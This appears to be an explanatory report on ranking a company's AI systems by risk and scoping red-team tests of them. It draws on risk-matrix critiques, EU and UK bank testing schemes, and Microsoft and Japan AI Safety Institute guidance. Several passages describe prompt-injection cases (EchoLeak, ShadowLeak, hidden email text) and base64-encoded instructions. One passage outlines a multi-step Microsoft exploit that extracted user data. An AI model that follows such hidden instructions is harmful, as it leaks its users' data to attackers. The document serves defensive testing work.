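Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this is a general problem. A matrix can still do something useful if it meets a few conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains in plain terms. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, a small change shouldn't move a risk straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one colouring works. With the cut-offs above, it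 allows these expected losses, in thousands of dollars:

| Colour | Cells | Possible expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low probability or low loss | 0 to 33 |
| Yellow | Both medium, or one medium and one high | 11 to 67 |
| Red | Both high | 45 to 100 |

In the matrix, every red risk is larger than every green one, but yellow risks overlap in size with both, so risk B can be yellow while the larger risk A is green.

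Many published matrices don't meet even these conditions. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reported on a review of oil industry matrices, which found that most of the papers examined had coloured them inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, but it is rated medium and the second is rated high.

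A single colour can also cover very different risks. A matrix whose loss scale ended at $500,000 would rate both the contract theft and the menu chatbot's embarrassing answer green, the theft because it is unlikely and the answer because it would cost little. But the theft's expected loss is 100 times as large. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

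Risk matrices do worst when frequent risks are small and rare ones are large. Cox found that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A company's AI systems may well fit this pattern, since chatbots make minor mistakes every day and agents with access to money or contracts occasionally make expensive ones.

People can also disagree about the ratings themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on a standard severity scale, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (high). Both were rating a flaw that experts had already analyzed, whereas a facilities manager who has to rate an untested chatbot has much less information.

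### Why weighted scores are fragile

A weighted score can combine more than two factors. The company rates each system from 1 to 5 on data sensitivity, exposure to outsiders and power to act, multiplies those ratings by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and adds up the results.

| | Data | Exposure | Actions | Score with levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with levels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
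| Email assistant | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| Payroll helper | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 11.5 |

The email assistant ranks first with the ordinary numbers. The last column uses the same ratings but makes each level count for twice as much as the one below, which puts the payroll helper first. Both sets of numbers put the levels in the right order, which is all an ordinal scale requires. Krisper objects to this kind of arithmetic because the numbers are only labels, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. The ranking also changes if the company keeps the ordinary numbers but swaps the weights for exposure and actions, which puts the payroll helper ahead by 4.2 to 3.9.

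Ratings also tend to bunch together. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of such methods, in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. With scores that close, a small change in one rating can move a system several places.

Still, scoring makes people look at the same factors for every system, and it's a reasonable way to cut 60 systems down to a dozen that deserve closer study. A company that uses it should try a few sets of weights and trust only the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

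### Expected loss with ranges

Krisper would replace ordinal scales with estimates in real units. For each risk scenario, someone estimates a plausible range for the annual probability and another for the cost. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the two, and repeats this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a range of expected losses, which shows how uncertain the estimates are.

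The table shows the method applied to invented scenarios for the three systems. The calculations assume that each input has a 90% chance of lying inside its range, that probability and cost vary independently, and that each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't fall below zero and are occasionally very high. These assumptions allow the results to be calculated directly.

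| Scenario | Annual probability | Cost | Middle estimate of expected loss | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant forwards contracts to a stranger | 0.5% to 8% | $125,000 to $2 million | $10,000 | $1,400 to $71,000 |
| Payroll helper diverts staff pay | 1% to 4% | $50,000 to $450,000 | $3,000 | $800 to $11,000 |
| Menu chatbot gives an embarrassing answer | 40% to 60% | $100 to $400 | $100 | $50 to $200 |

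The menu chatbot is clearly last. The email assistant probably belongs ahead of the payroll helper, but their ranges overlap, and there is about a 20% chance that the true order is reversed. A single figure for each would have hidden this uncertainty. The email assistant's average is about $20,000, which is higher than its middle estimate because a few draws combine a high probability with a high cost.

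Expected loss treats a frequent small loss and a rare ruinous one as equal if their averages match. Krisper's method distinguishes them by plotting a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the probability of losing more than any given amount. Under the same assumptions, the chance of losing over $1 million in a year is about 0.6% for the contract theft and 0.005% for the diverted pay. A company that could absorb a smaller payroll loss but not a seven-figure one has another reason to test the email assistant first.

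Krisper's research group was developing a quantitative tool when the paper came out, so it had a stake in the argument. The paper also concedes that both approaches suffer if the analyst forgets an important factor. For example, a simulation of contract theft doesn't cover false summaries that lead employees to quote the wrong price unless someone adds that scenario. The main practical difficulty, though, is finding probabilities to use in the simulation.

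### Where the probabilities come from

Insurers can estimate the probability of house fires from decades of claims, but no comparable record exists for AI systems. No one is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data from customers, even though the flaw existed for at least four months. A company that relied on past incidents would have put the probability of such a theft at zero.

Some thefts might also go unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail inbox. Hidden instructions in an email could make the feature send inbox data to an attacker's web address. The request came from the service itself, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. There was no evidence of public attacks on victims in that case either, but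 a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that such a system is safe.

It helps to split the probability into how often someone will seriously try and how often an attempt succeeds. A red team can measure the success rate, which was 6% in the invented mail-theft engagement. If the company expects about one serious attempt every three years, the annual probability is about 2%. If it expects ten a year, each with an independent 6% chance, the probability of at least one success that year is 46%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since an attacker learns from failures and may send the same text many times. Even so, the uncertainty is mostly about how often attackers will try, which more testing won't resolve.

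Before the first test, even the success rate has to come from other sources, such as published tests of similar products or the judgement of people who attack them professionally. It's best to collect each person's estimate separately, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others, and to record the reasons for each estimate.

The company can often rank systems without a precise probability by working out what probability would change the order. If contract theft would cost $500,000 and the payroll helper's expected loss is $3,000, the email assistant drops below the payroll helper only if the chance of theft is under 0.6% a year. The head of IT may not know whether the true figure is 2% or 5% but still be confident that it's above 0.6%.

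### When to settle for tiers

If the ranges for two systems overlap heavily, or if plausible changes to the weights reverse their order, the evidence supports putting them in the same tier but not ranking one above the other. A matrix can only sort systems into tiers, because it can't distinguish between risks in the same cell. Three tiers are usually enough to plan a year of testing: systems to test this year, those to test if money remains, and those to leave alone for now.

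Within a tier, the company can choose on practical grounds. It might start with a system that no one has ever tested, or one whose launch it can still delay, and put off a system that the supplier will replace in the spring. It should record these as its actual reasons. Scoring one system at 4.1 and another at 3.9 implies a precision that the company doesn't have, and a director may later read the scores as proof that the second system was safer.

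### When to rank again

Quinn and colleagues warn that risk conditions can change often and drastically, so managers should be ready to adjust their assessments between regular reviews. For AI systems, the most useful triggers for reassessment are changes to inventory entries.

A new tool can change a system's rank. If the payroll helper can now make payments without a clerk's approval, its old rating no longer applies. New data can have the same effect, as when the facilities manager connected the menu chatbot to the staff database. A new model may follow instructions more readily or refuse different things, even if the system's permissions stay the same. New users matter too, since a chatbot built for staff faces many more attackers once the company puts it on its public website.

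Changes in how people use an AI system are easy to miss, but they can make a failure more damaging even when the software stays the same. For example, the sales team might gradually stop checking the email assistant's summaries, or start relying on it to handle all the renewals. An annual review can catch this drift if someone asks the people who use the system, as well as its owner, how they work now.

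The other triggers need a quicker response. OWASP advises building risk assessment into the deployment process instead of leaving it until after launch. A company could require anyone who wants to connect an AI system to a new tool or database to update the system's inventory entry first. For bought software, it could ask suppliers to give notice before they add AI features or switch models, and assign someone to read the notices.

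## How financial regulators tie red team tests to critical functions

So far, the company has ranked its own systems, and nobody outside has checked its reasoning. But regulators require Europe's largest banks to attack their own live systems, starting from the business functions whose loss would harm them most. A public authority must approve the scope first.

Regulators call this *threat-led penetration testing*, although it is closer to red teaming than to an ordinary penetration test. The UK scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, according to the Bank of England's online guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank's framework, TIBER-EU, followed in May 2018, according to the bank's guide for significant banks (ECB, 2025).

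The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) then made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms at least once every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the technical standards, which closely follow TIBER-EU and set a minimum length for the tests and a minimum number of scenarios. By default, the standards apply to systemically important banks, the largest insurers, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the main exchanges and clearing houses. An authority can exempt one of these firms or add another.

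| | EU test under DORA | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the functions | The firm, with the authority's approval | The regulator |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Testing | At least 12 weeks of active attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| When a test takes place | At least every three years | At the regulator's request, at the firm's own request, or after an incident |

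### From functions to flags

A *critical or important function* is one whose disruption would materially damage a firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. The firm lists all these functions, then chooses which to test. It has to consider how far a failure would spread through the financial system, how much its daily business depends on the function, and whether another provider could take over.

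The firm must also give a written reason for every critical function it leaves out. This makes it harder to quietly drop an awkward function, and it gives later readers a list of omissions, which both invented reports on the email assistant lacked.

For each function in scope, the firm then identifies the supporting computer systems, the countries that use them and any outside suppliers that run them. Asking for suppliers by name keeps outsourced systems from being overlooked.

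The firm next proposes *flags*, the specific things testers must try to achieve in those systems. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) gives an example that starts with payments between banks. One system supporting these payments is the gateway to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The flag for the gateway is to demonstrate a theft of funds by changing the receiving accounts, a loss of integrity. A second flag, for SWIFT's network infrastructure, is to show that an attacker could delay or stop transactions, a loss of availability. Each flag must include a success criterion that defines what counts as reaching it.

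The firm has six months from the authority's notification to submit all this in a scope document. Its management body must approve the document, and so must the authority, which checks that it is complete and would produce an effective test.

Under CBEST, by contrast, the regulator names the important business services, and the firm proposes the systems behind them, using an impact assessment to justify its choices. They then agree on the "compromise actions", CBEST's equivalent of flags. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* shows why a firm shouldn't control the scope alone, as it tells testing companies to report a client they suspect of excluding vulnerable or important systems, tipping off its security staff, or pressing for a favourable report.

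### From threats to scenarios

A threat intelligence provider, always from outside the firm, now studies who is likely to attack the firm and how. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and employees' posts that an attacker could use. It also proposes scenarios that target every function in scope. The European Commission requires the intelligence team to be separate from the testers, even if the same company supplies both, so that the people who carry out the attacks don't decide on their own which attacks are realistic.

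The employee leading the test for the firm then selects at least three scenarios, considering the authority's views and whether the testers think each one is feasible. At least one must involve a loss of availability, one a loss of integrity and one a loss of confidentiality. Only one scenario may depart from the threat intelligence and use an invented, forward-looking threat.

The ECB accepts that the team may never test some functions in scope, because the final scenarios depend on the threat intelligence. The certificate that the authority issues at the end must identify any such function. Someone who reads only the original scope document could easily overestimate what the test covered.

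Before attacking, the testers write a plan that sets out each scenario's attacker, goals, flags and expected route, along with the techniques they may and may not use. The firm's control team (the few employees who manage the test) and the authority must both approve the plan.

### Who can change the scope during the test

The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks to give testers time to go through every stage and reach the flags. The firm's defenders don't know about it, since they would probably be more alert than usual if they did. Testers report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers.

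The control team's leader and the authority's test managers must both approve any change to the timeline, scope, target systems or flags, and the revised plan must still allow an effective test. The ECB expects flags to change as the work progresses. If the test threatens to damage data or disrupt a critical service, the leader can suspend it. When CBEST testers find promising routes outside the agreed scope, the Bank of England encourages firms to consider them for later tests.

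If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as an account on an internal network, so that they can try the next stage. Otherwise, they could spend all 12 weeks on strong outer defences and never test the systems behind them. The final report has to list every leg-up, every flag the testers reached and every flag they missed.

### What it costs

The EU standards specify staff and time but no price. The threat intelligence team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and another member with at least two. An external red team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Those three testers working full time for 12 weeks would use 180 tester-days, or seven and a half times the email assistant's budget of 24. The standards don't require full-time work, so this figure only indicates scale, and it excludes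 the control team and the authority's staff.

The tests also take a long time. A firm would need about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority takes to review documents, if it used the full six months for scoping, four weeks for threat intelligence, the minimum 12 weeks for the attack, ten weeks for the reports and a joint replay of the attack, and eight weeks for the summary and repair plan. A CBEST assessment takes nine to 12 months on average, although the indicative phases in its guide add up to 34 weeks.

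The Commission limits the tests to firms for which the tests' complexity and risk are justified. A company with two or three AI engagements a year couldn't afford the whole procedure, but most of the expense comes after the scope document is written. Listing functions, systems, flags and exclusions might take a few days if the company already has an inventory.

### Whether AI systems have entered these tests

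By late 2026, testers were using AI in threat-led testing. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 providers by CREST, the membership body that accredits CBEST testers. Of those providers, 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting and assessment. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about autonomy let AI carry out tests on its own. Scope and operational control were among the top three delivery risks for 68% of respondents, which is understandable because a tool that goes out of scope could reach a live payment system.

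Supervisors have mostly discussed AI as an attacker's tool. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the heads of significant banks, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board warned that AI models could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed (Buch, 2026). The letter asked for action plans by October 31, 2026, and said DORA's requirements were still valid, but didn't mention threat-led penetration testing.

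Later that month, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) went further. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests that firms include AI components in their inventories and simulate AI-assisted attacks in their resilience tests. These are examples for firms to consider, not new legal requirements. The ESAs also warn that annual penetration tests may be too infrequent against attackers who use AI, which suggests that DORA's minimum of one red team test every three years may be too infrequent as well.

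It is harder to tell whether testers have attacked a bank's own AI systems. The EU standards never mention AI, but they cover any computer system that supports a critical function, so a model that approves payments would presumably qualify. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which testers used 469 successful tactics. The weaknesses were familiar ones, such as poor passwords, unpatched systems and staff who fell for fraudulent messages. None of the published findings concerns a firm's own AI system, but the Bank combines results across firms, so testers could have attacked such a system without the test appearing in the summary.

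Authorities are also paying more attention to AI systems as targets outside these schemes. In July 2026, the Thai government agency ETDA held what the news site bangkokbiznews (2026) describes as the country's first AI red teaming exercise, which simulated attacks on AI systems and started with the financial sector. By October, US and European regulators were also scrutinising banks' AI agents, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

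### What an AI engagement can borrow

The path from function to flag works well for an AI system that can act. The second column here is invented.

| | ECB's payment example | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Payments between banks | Agreeing and renewing contracts |
| Supporting system | SWIFT gateway | The assistant and the mailboxes it reads |
| Kind of loss | Integrity | Confidentiality |
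| Flag | Demonstrate theft by changing the receiving accounts | A planted contract reaches an address the testers control |

Starting with contracts keeps the team from choosing targets based on what its software can attack, and gives a director a reason to care about the result. But a list based on critical functions can miss the menu chatbot, because no critical function depends on it, even if the chatbot can read the staff database. The company still has to trace what each AI system can reach, as it did for the ranking.

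The approval step is easy to copy without a regulator. The head of IT could propose the scope, and someone who isn't responsible for the assistant, perhaps the head of internal audit, could approve it and any later changes. The approver would need enough technical help to notice a missing system. An internal approver is also easier to pressure than a central bank, so the written reasons for exclusions matter even more.

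Leg-ups are useful too. If the testers still cannot get hostile mail past the spam filter after three days, the company could place the message directly in a test mailbox and record that it did so. The result would show how the assistant handles the message, without implying that an outsider could have delivered it.

The limit of one invented threat suits AI systems less well, because threat intelligence relies heavily on what attackers have already done, and there is little record of attacks on AI systems. A scenario based on EchoLeak might have looked speculative before researchers found the flaw. An AI engagement may need more than one scenario that no known attacker has tried.

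### Where the procedure stops fitting

A bank's chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that she can skip a loan payment. The EU test plan requires a simulated attacker with a motive and a route to a flag, but in this case a customer has only asked a question. Classifying the false answer as a loss of integrity wouldn't help testers who are looking for an intruder. The bank needs a separate objective for harmful output and a threat model that includes ordinary users as well as attackers.

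Flags also suit systems that behave the same way each time. If testers change a receiving account once, they have shown that it's possible. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an AI engagement also needs repeated trials and a success rate. Those trials are hard to keep secret, because 200 hostile emails could alert the defenders whose normal reactions the test is supposed to measure. It may be better to measure the assistant's success rate openly on test mailboxes and run a few covert attacks separately.

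Suppliers cause a third difficulty. The EU standards allow a supplier's staff to join the control team, and several banks that share a supplier can run a pooled test with at least one scenario covering the supplier's systems. That could work for a payment processor that changes its software on a known schedule. But a company that rents a language model may be able to attack only its own assistant, not the supplier's servers. Under CBEST, testers must have permission for every system in scope or risk breaking the UK's Computer Misuse Act. The supplier might also replace the model a month after the test, and the next compulsory test could be almost three years away. The ESAs plan to cover AI-related risks when they examine critical technology suppliers in 2027, which may give supervisors information about systems that individual banks can't test.

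## Turning a ranked system into an objective that a test can answer

The email assistant is near the top of the company's list, and the company has 24 tester-days to test it. A bank at this stage would narrow a critical function down to a flag, and a supervisor would check the result. The company has no supervisor, and its assistant can fail in ways a payment gateway can't, so the company needs its own way to turn a system's name into a question a test can answer.

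### Starting from the damage

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises other teams to start with a harm that could occur in the real world, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. In the Microsoft team's experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting with a list of attack techniques.

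They describe each case in five parts. The *system* is the whole product under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, who may be hostile or an ordinary user. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps for repeating the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the *impact* is the resulting damage. Three of Microsoft's examples follow.

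| | Email assistant | Video-processing product | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user | A user in distress |
| Tactics | An email with hidden text that tells the assistant to show a malicious link | Scan the product's services, then upload a specially made video file | Long conversations in which the user mentions depression or self-harm |
| Weakness | Language models struggle to separate instructions from data | An outdated video component | Poor safety training |
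| Impact | Stolen data or malware, depending on the link | Access to internal resources | Damage to the user's mental health |

Impact is the last row in the table, but the company should fill it in first. The worst result might be that a competitor reads a contract a month before it comes up for renewal. For that to happen, the text of the contract has to leave the company, so the next step is to list the ways it could leave through the assistant. The assistant could attach it to a reply, paste it into a calendar invitation, or put it in a web address, as happened with EchoLeak. Then the company asks who could trigger each of these. A team that started with "try prompt injection" might have tested the same things, but it might also have spent a week getting the assistant to write rude text, which wouldn't show whether a contract could leak.

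Working backwards also keeps ordinary software flaws in scope. The weakness in the video product had nothing to do with its AI model, so a contract limited to "AI-specific attacks" would have excluded it. In another operation, Microsoft's team used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of internal functions. The team then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Someone who saw only the first step might have dismissed it as a curiosity.

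The five parts describe a case well but don't help a team choose between cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise that any single framework tends to be too restrictive and encourage other teams to use whichever parts suit them.

### Leaving out attacks that can't work

Microsoft's team asks what the system can do and where people use it. The answers help the team anticipate the damage and show which attacks to skip.

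An attacker can disguise an instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger models can often decode it, so they may follow the hidden instruction. A small model may be unable to decode it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained". Testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste the team's time. Similarly, the team may not need to test whether a model with only a rudimentary knowledge of chemical weapons would help someone make one.

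More capable models can be easier to attack in less obvious ways. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 series, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them more likely to follow malicious ones.

The company can check whether the assistant reads base64 in five minutes by encoding a harmless sentence and asking what it says. If the assistant can't read it, the testers can drop base64 attacks, but they should record the reason and the model version, because the owner could later switch to a more capable model or add a tool that decodes attachments before the model sees them.

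A system can be worth testing even if its model is weak, since a weak model with access to a mail account can still forward a contract. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that using a model to summarise patient records carries a much greater risk than using the same model to help with creative writing. The model's capabilities help a team choose its attacks, but the damage those attacks could do depends largely on how the system is used.

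A team can also leave out attacks that are hard to carry out. Some research attacks calculate how each small change to an input would alter the model's output, which typically requires full access to the model. Most commercial products don't allow that, and real attackers tend to use simpler methods. A company that rents its model can usually skip these attacks and start with attacks written in plain language.

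### From a system diagram to a list of scenarios

Microsoft's advice assumes that someone already knows what the worst damage would be. The Japan AI Safety Institute sets out three steps for working this out as a group.

The attack planner first maps how text flows between the language model and everything connected to it. If the product uses separate models to write search queries, compose answers and check them, the map shows each one separately. Next, the planner lists the information worth protecting in each component and decides how high a standard to set for each of seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. A system that handles no personal information, for example, doesn't need a high standard for privacy. Third, in the joint session, technical staff judge feasibility and business staff judge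 damage.

The institute's example of a model that writes operating-system commands shows why the map comes first. Without an arrow on the map from the model to the operating system, a command to delete every file is only odd text on a screen. When the arrow is there, both groups can see what they have to assess.

The institute then divides the attack into three questions. Can a malicious prompt get past the input checks and reach the model? If so, can it make the model write a command that the developers didn't intend? Will the system run that command despite any checks on the output, and what damage would it do? With these questions separated, the owner learns which barrier stopped a failed attack. If only the input filter stopped it, rewording the prompt once might be enough to cause the damage.

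An annex to the guide applies the steps to a chatbot that answers staff questions from a company's internal documents. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists seven scenarios for this chatbot. In one, an administrator accidentally uploads a document that users shouldn't see. This scenario gets the highest rating for both feasibility and impact, even though it involves no attacker.

The team rates each scenario on a grid of feasibility against impact. Feasibility is high if an attack needs no special knowledge and works with common tools, and low if it needs advanced expertise or special privileges. Impact is high if, for instance, the whole system stops or confidential information leaks directly. The leader of the exercise keeps any scenario with an overall rating of medium or above.

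The team kept six of the seven scenarios. In the one it dropped, users can read documents they have no right to see because the chatbot's permissions don't match those of the document store. Its impact was high, but the team lowered its feasibility from medium-to-high to low because the environment didn't manage access rights, so there was presumably no restriction to get around.

On the annex's grid, high impact and low feasibility give a medium rating, which should have kept the scenario in. The worksheet instead lists it as "medium to low" and leaves it out. The institute presents the grid only as an example, so the mismatch isn't serious, but it shows why the written reason is more useful than the rating. A company whose document store does restrict access can see that the reason doesn't apply to it and put the scenario back.

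In August 2026, the guide's page and the publications list on the Japan AI Safety Institute's website showed no version newer than 1.10, from March 2025. The seven concerns come from a companion document, the institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), which the institute revised on July 7, 2026 because AI agents had become common. The revision adds items for evaluating agents, according to a summary by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). A company scoping a test of an agent should therefore take its list of concerns from the revised document, though the institute's page offers that version only in Japanese.

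### What the threat model rules in and out

Six scenarios are still too many for 24 tester-days, and a one-line scenario doesn't specify what testers may try. The threat model addresses both problems. CSET explains that it limits which tests are allowed and determines how to judge the system's behavior. CSET also compares two threat models from real exercises.

One threat model concerns an office assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private company data. The attackers know something about the system, and the failure is that the assistant follows hidden instructions and sends them the data. The other concerns a general chatbot that has some legal knowledge and can only hold conversations. Its users may know little about the law or AI's weaknesses. The failure is that the chatbot gives false legal information, and a user who relies on it in court could be fined.

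Hidden text in an attachment is an obvious attack to try on the office assistant, but it would be pointless on the chatbot, whose threat model doesn't include anyone trying to trick it. The chatbot's testers should ask questions the way a worried tenant would, with relevant facts missing or in the wrong order. A tester who spends an hour using role-play to get the chatbot to invent a law learns what a determined trickster can do, which belongs to a different threat model.

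The way to judge the results differs just as much. Testers can check a mail log to see whether the office assistant sent out the data, and the tone of its reply is irrelevant. Someone who knows the law has to read the chatbot's answers, because the dangerous ones will probably be fluent and polite. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models can make simple judgments, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so their team has relied on human experts in several operations. The choice of threat model therefore affects whom the company has to hire.

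Whether a refusal is a good result also depends on the system. CSET lists declining to give legal advice as a possible defence for the chatbot, so a refusal there is a good result. If the email assistant refuses to summarise a customer's message, no data leaks, but the employee doesn't get the summary.

Suppose the company's assistant summarises a supplier's email and gives the notice period as 30 days when it's really 90. This could be the most important finding of the week if the threat model is about employees who trust false summaries. It isn't a finding under a threat model about stolen mail, so testers working from that one should write it down but not spend the next three days looking for similar errors.

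### Four tests of a draft objective

Once the company has defined an impact, an actor and a threat model, it can draft the objective. SpecterOps recommends checking that the objective is specific, answerable, actionable and relevant.

A *specific* objective concerns an asset or an outcome and leaves the method open. SpecterOps gives "obtain domain administrator credentials" (the login that controls a company's Windows network) as an example of a weak objective. A better objective is to find out whether an attacker who has an employee's workstation could reach confidential customer data. The login is often only one way to get the data, and a team that concentrates on it may miss the others. "Jailbreak the assistant" has the same defect, since a stranger might get the contract without breaking any of the model's safety rules.

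SpecterOps would replace "test our AI chatbot" with asking whether an ordinary user could reach other people's conversations or run code on the machines behind the product. That is much better, but it combines two outcomes that probably have different causes and different people to fix them. The question should be split in two, since the firm itself prefers one primary objective.

An objective is *answerable* if testers can settle it within the engagement's agreed limits. "Assess our security posture" has no natural end, whereas testers can tell when they have got into a database of payment-card details. If they never get in, how much they can conclude depends on the success criterion and the number of attempts.

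To check that an objective is *actionable*, SpecterOps asks what the organisation would do if the attack succeeded. "We would prioritise remediation" is a good answer. "It would be interesting to know" means the objective needs more work, and "we probably wouldn't change anything" means the company should drop it. The best person to ask is whoever controls the budget for repairs. If the head of IT says the company would switch off automatic sending that day, the mail-theft objective is clearly actionable.

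Sometimes a test is unnecessary because the company can make the fix without it. If the company would respond to a finding by narrowing the menu chatbot's access to the staff database, it can do that now and use its tester-days to investigate something it doesn't already know.

A *relevant* objective reflects a real risk to the business. Ranking the systems by risk mostly ensures this, but a team can still pick a trivial question about an important system, such as whether an attacker can make the email assistant mislabel a calendar entry.

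Most of the objectives that SpecterOps finds valuable test whether an attacker can reach an important asset, whether the defenders would notice, whether they could contain the attack, or whether something the company believes about its security is true. The last kind suits AI products because their owners often rely on beliefs that nobody has checked. For example, the head of IT might believe that an employee would notice a strange message in the sent-mail folder. The company could test that belief directly and use the result to decide whether it needs an approval step.

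The firm also separates strategic objectives from tactical ones. The strategic objective is what the engagement has to achieve, and it goes in the statement of work. The tactical objectives describe how the team will pursue it, and they go in the rules of engagement. For the email assistant, "find out whether a stranger can obtain our contracts" is strategic, and "get the planted contract out of test mailbox three" is tactical. If mailbox three breaks, the team should be able to use mailbox four without renegotiating the statement of work.

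### Three vague goals, rewritten

The following examples are invented, and each starts with the kind of sentence a client might send to a testing firm.

In the objective "Make sure nobody can steal our data through the email assistant," "data" could mean anything from contracts to staff schedules, so the company starts with the loss it fears most, a competitor obtaining a contract before renewal. It then needs to specify who might carry out the attack. Its two earlier engagements both left out employees with a grudge, whose messages to colleagues don't pass through the filter for outside mail.

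Working backwards, the employee needs a contract that only a colleague can open, and the colleague's assistant can open it. A first draft might be "test prompt injection from internal email". It specifies a method, so it fails SpecterOps's test of being specific, and it would exclude a simple request such as "please send me the latest version". The company settles on this:

*Can an employee with an ordinary mail account use a colleague's assistant to obtain a contract that the employee has no permission to open?*

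The head of IT now has to say what the company would do if the answer is yes. The likely fix after the mail-theft engagement was to make employees approve anything that leaves the company. That wouldn't stop the same theft by this new actor, because the contract goes from one internal mailbox to another. The company would have to require approval for internal attachments too, or make the assistant check the recipient's permissions.

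**"Check that the payroll helper doesn't do anything it shouldn't."** The damage to avoid is someone's salary going into the wrong account on payday. Changing bank details is the helper's job, so the natural first draft, "can we get the helper to change bank details?", doesn't describe a failure. The objective has to state whose authority is missing, because the same action by an agent can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it.

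The actor is an employee who poses as a colleague and writes that they have changed banks. The helper prepares the change, and a clerk approves it. If the testers stop once the helper has prepared the change, they will learn about the model but not about the pay run. If they include a clerk who is checking 300 changes that day, they will learn whether the last safeguard works. The company includes the clerk, on a copy of the payroll system:

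*Can an employee with an ordinary login use the payroll helper to redirect a colleague's pay, while a clerk checks changes as usual?*

The Japanese method of dividing an attack works well here. The testers record whether the request reached the model, whether the helper prepared the change, and whether the clerk approved it. If the attack succeeds, the head of HR would have someone phone employees before changing their bank details. The objective leaves out honest mistakes, such as a request to update J. Novak when two employees have that name. Testing for these mistakes needs a different actor and belongs among the secondary objectives.

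**"Make sure the menu chatbot doesn't give harmful advice."** The worst plausible result is that an employee with a nut allergy asks about the soup, is told it is safe and becomes seriously ill. The chatbot's expected loss of $100 a year was based on an embarrassing answer. Serious illness is so much worse that the company should also correct its ranking.

This scenario has no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. So the testers leave jailbreaks aside and write as ordinary users would, misspelling dishes and asking questions such as "is the soup ok for me?" ten messages after mentioning the allergy.

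They also have to decide which answers are harmful. For its tests with distressed users, Microsoft was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that cover the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and the possible harm to the user by severity. The company can do the same on a small scale with the head chef. "I can't confirm that, please ask the kitchen" is acceptable, and "should be fine" is not if the recipe contains nuts. A mistake about nuts is also more serious than a mistake about whether a dish is vegetarian. The objective becomes:

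*When an employee with a nut allergy asks in everyday language whether a dish is safe, does the chatbot approve dishes that contain nuts according to the kitchen's ingredient list?*

If it does, the facilities manager will switch off allergy answers and direct people to the printed list. The testers need to ask each question more than once, because the answers vary. Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender stereotypes.

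### Questions to answer before agreeing the scope

People can agree on a well-written objective without noticing that they disagree about the details. A 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues includes a bank of questions based on their review of public exercises and research papers, and several of the questions affect scope. The table gives possible answers for the objective about an employee stealing a contract.

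| Question | Company's answer |
|---|---|
| Which version of the system will the team test? | The assistant that staff use on June 1, with its model version and standing instructions on record |
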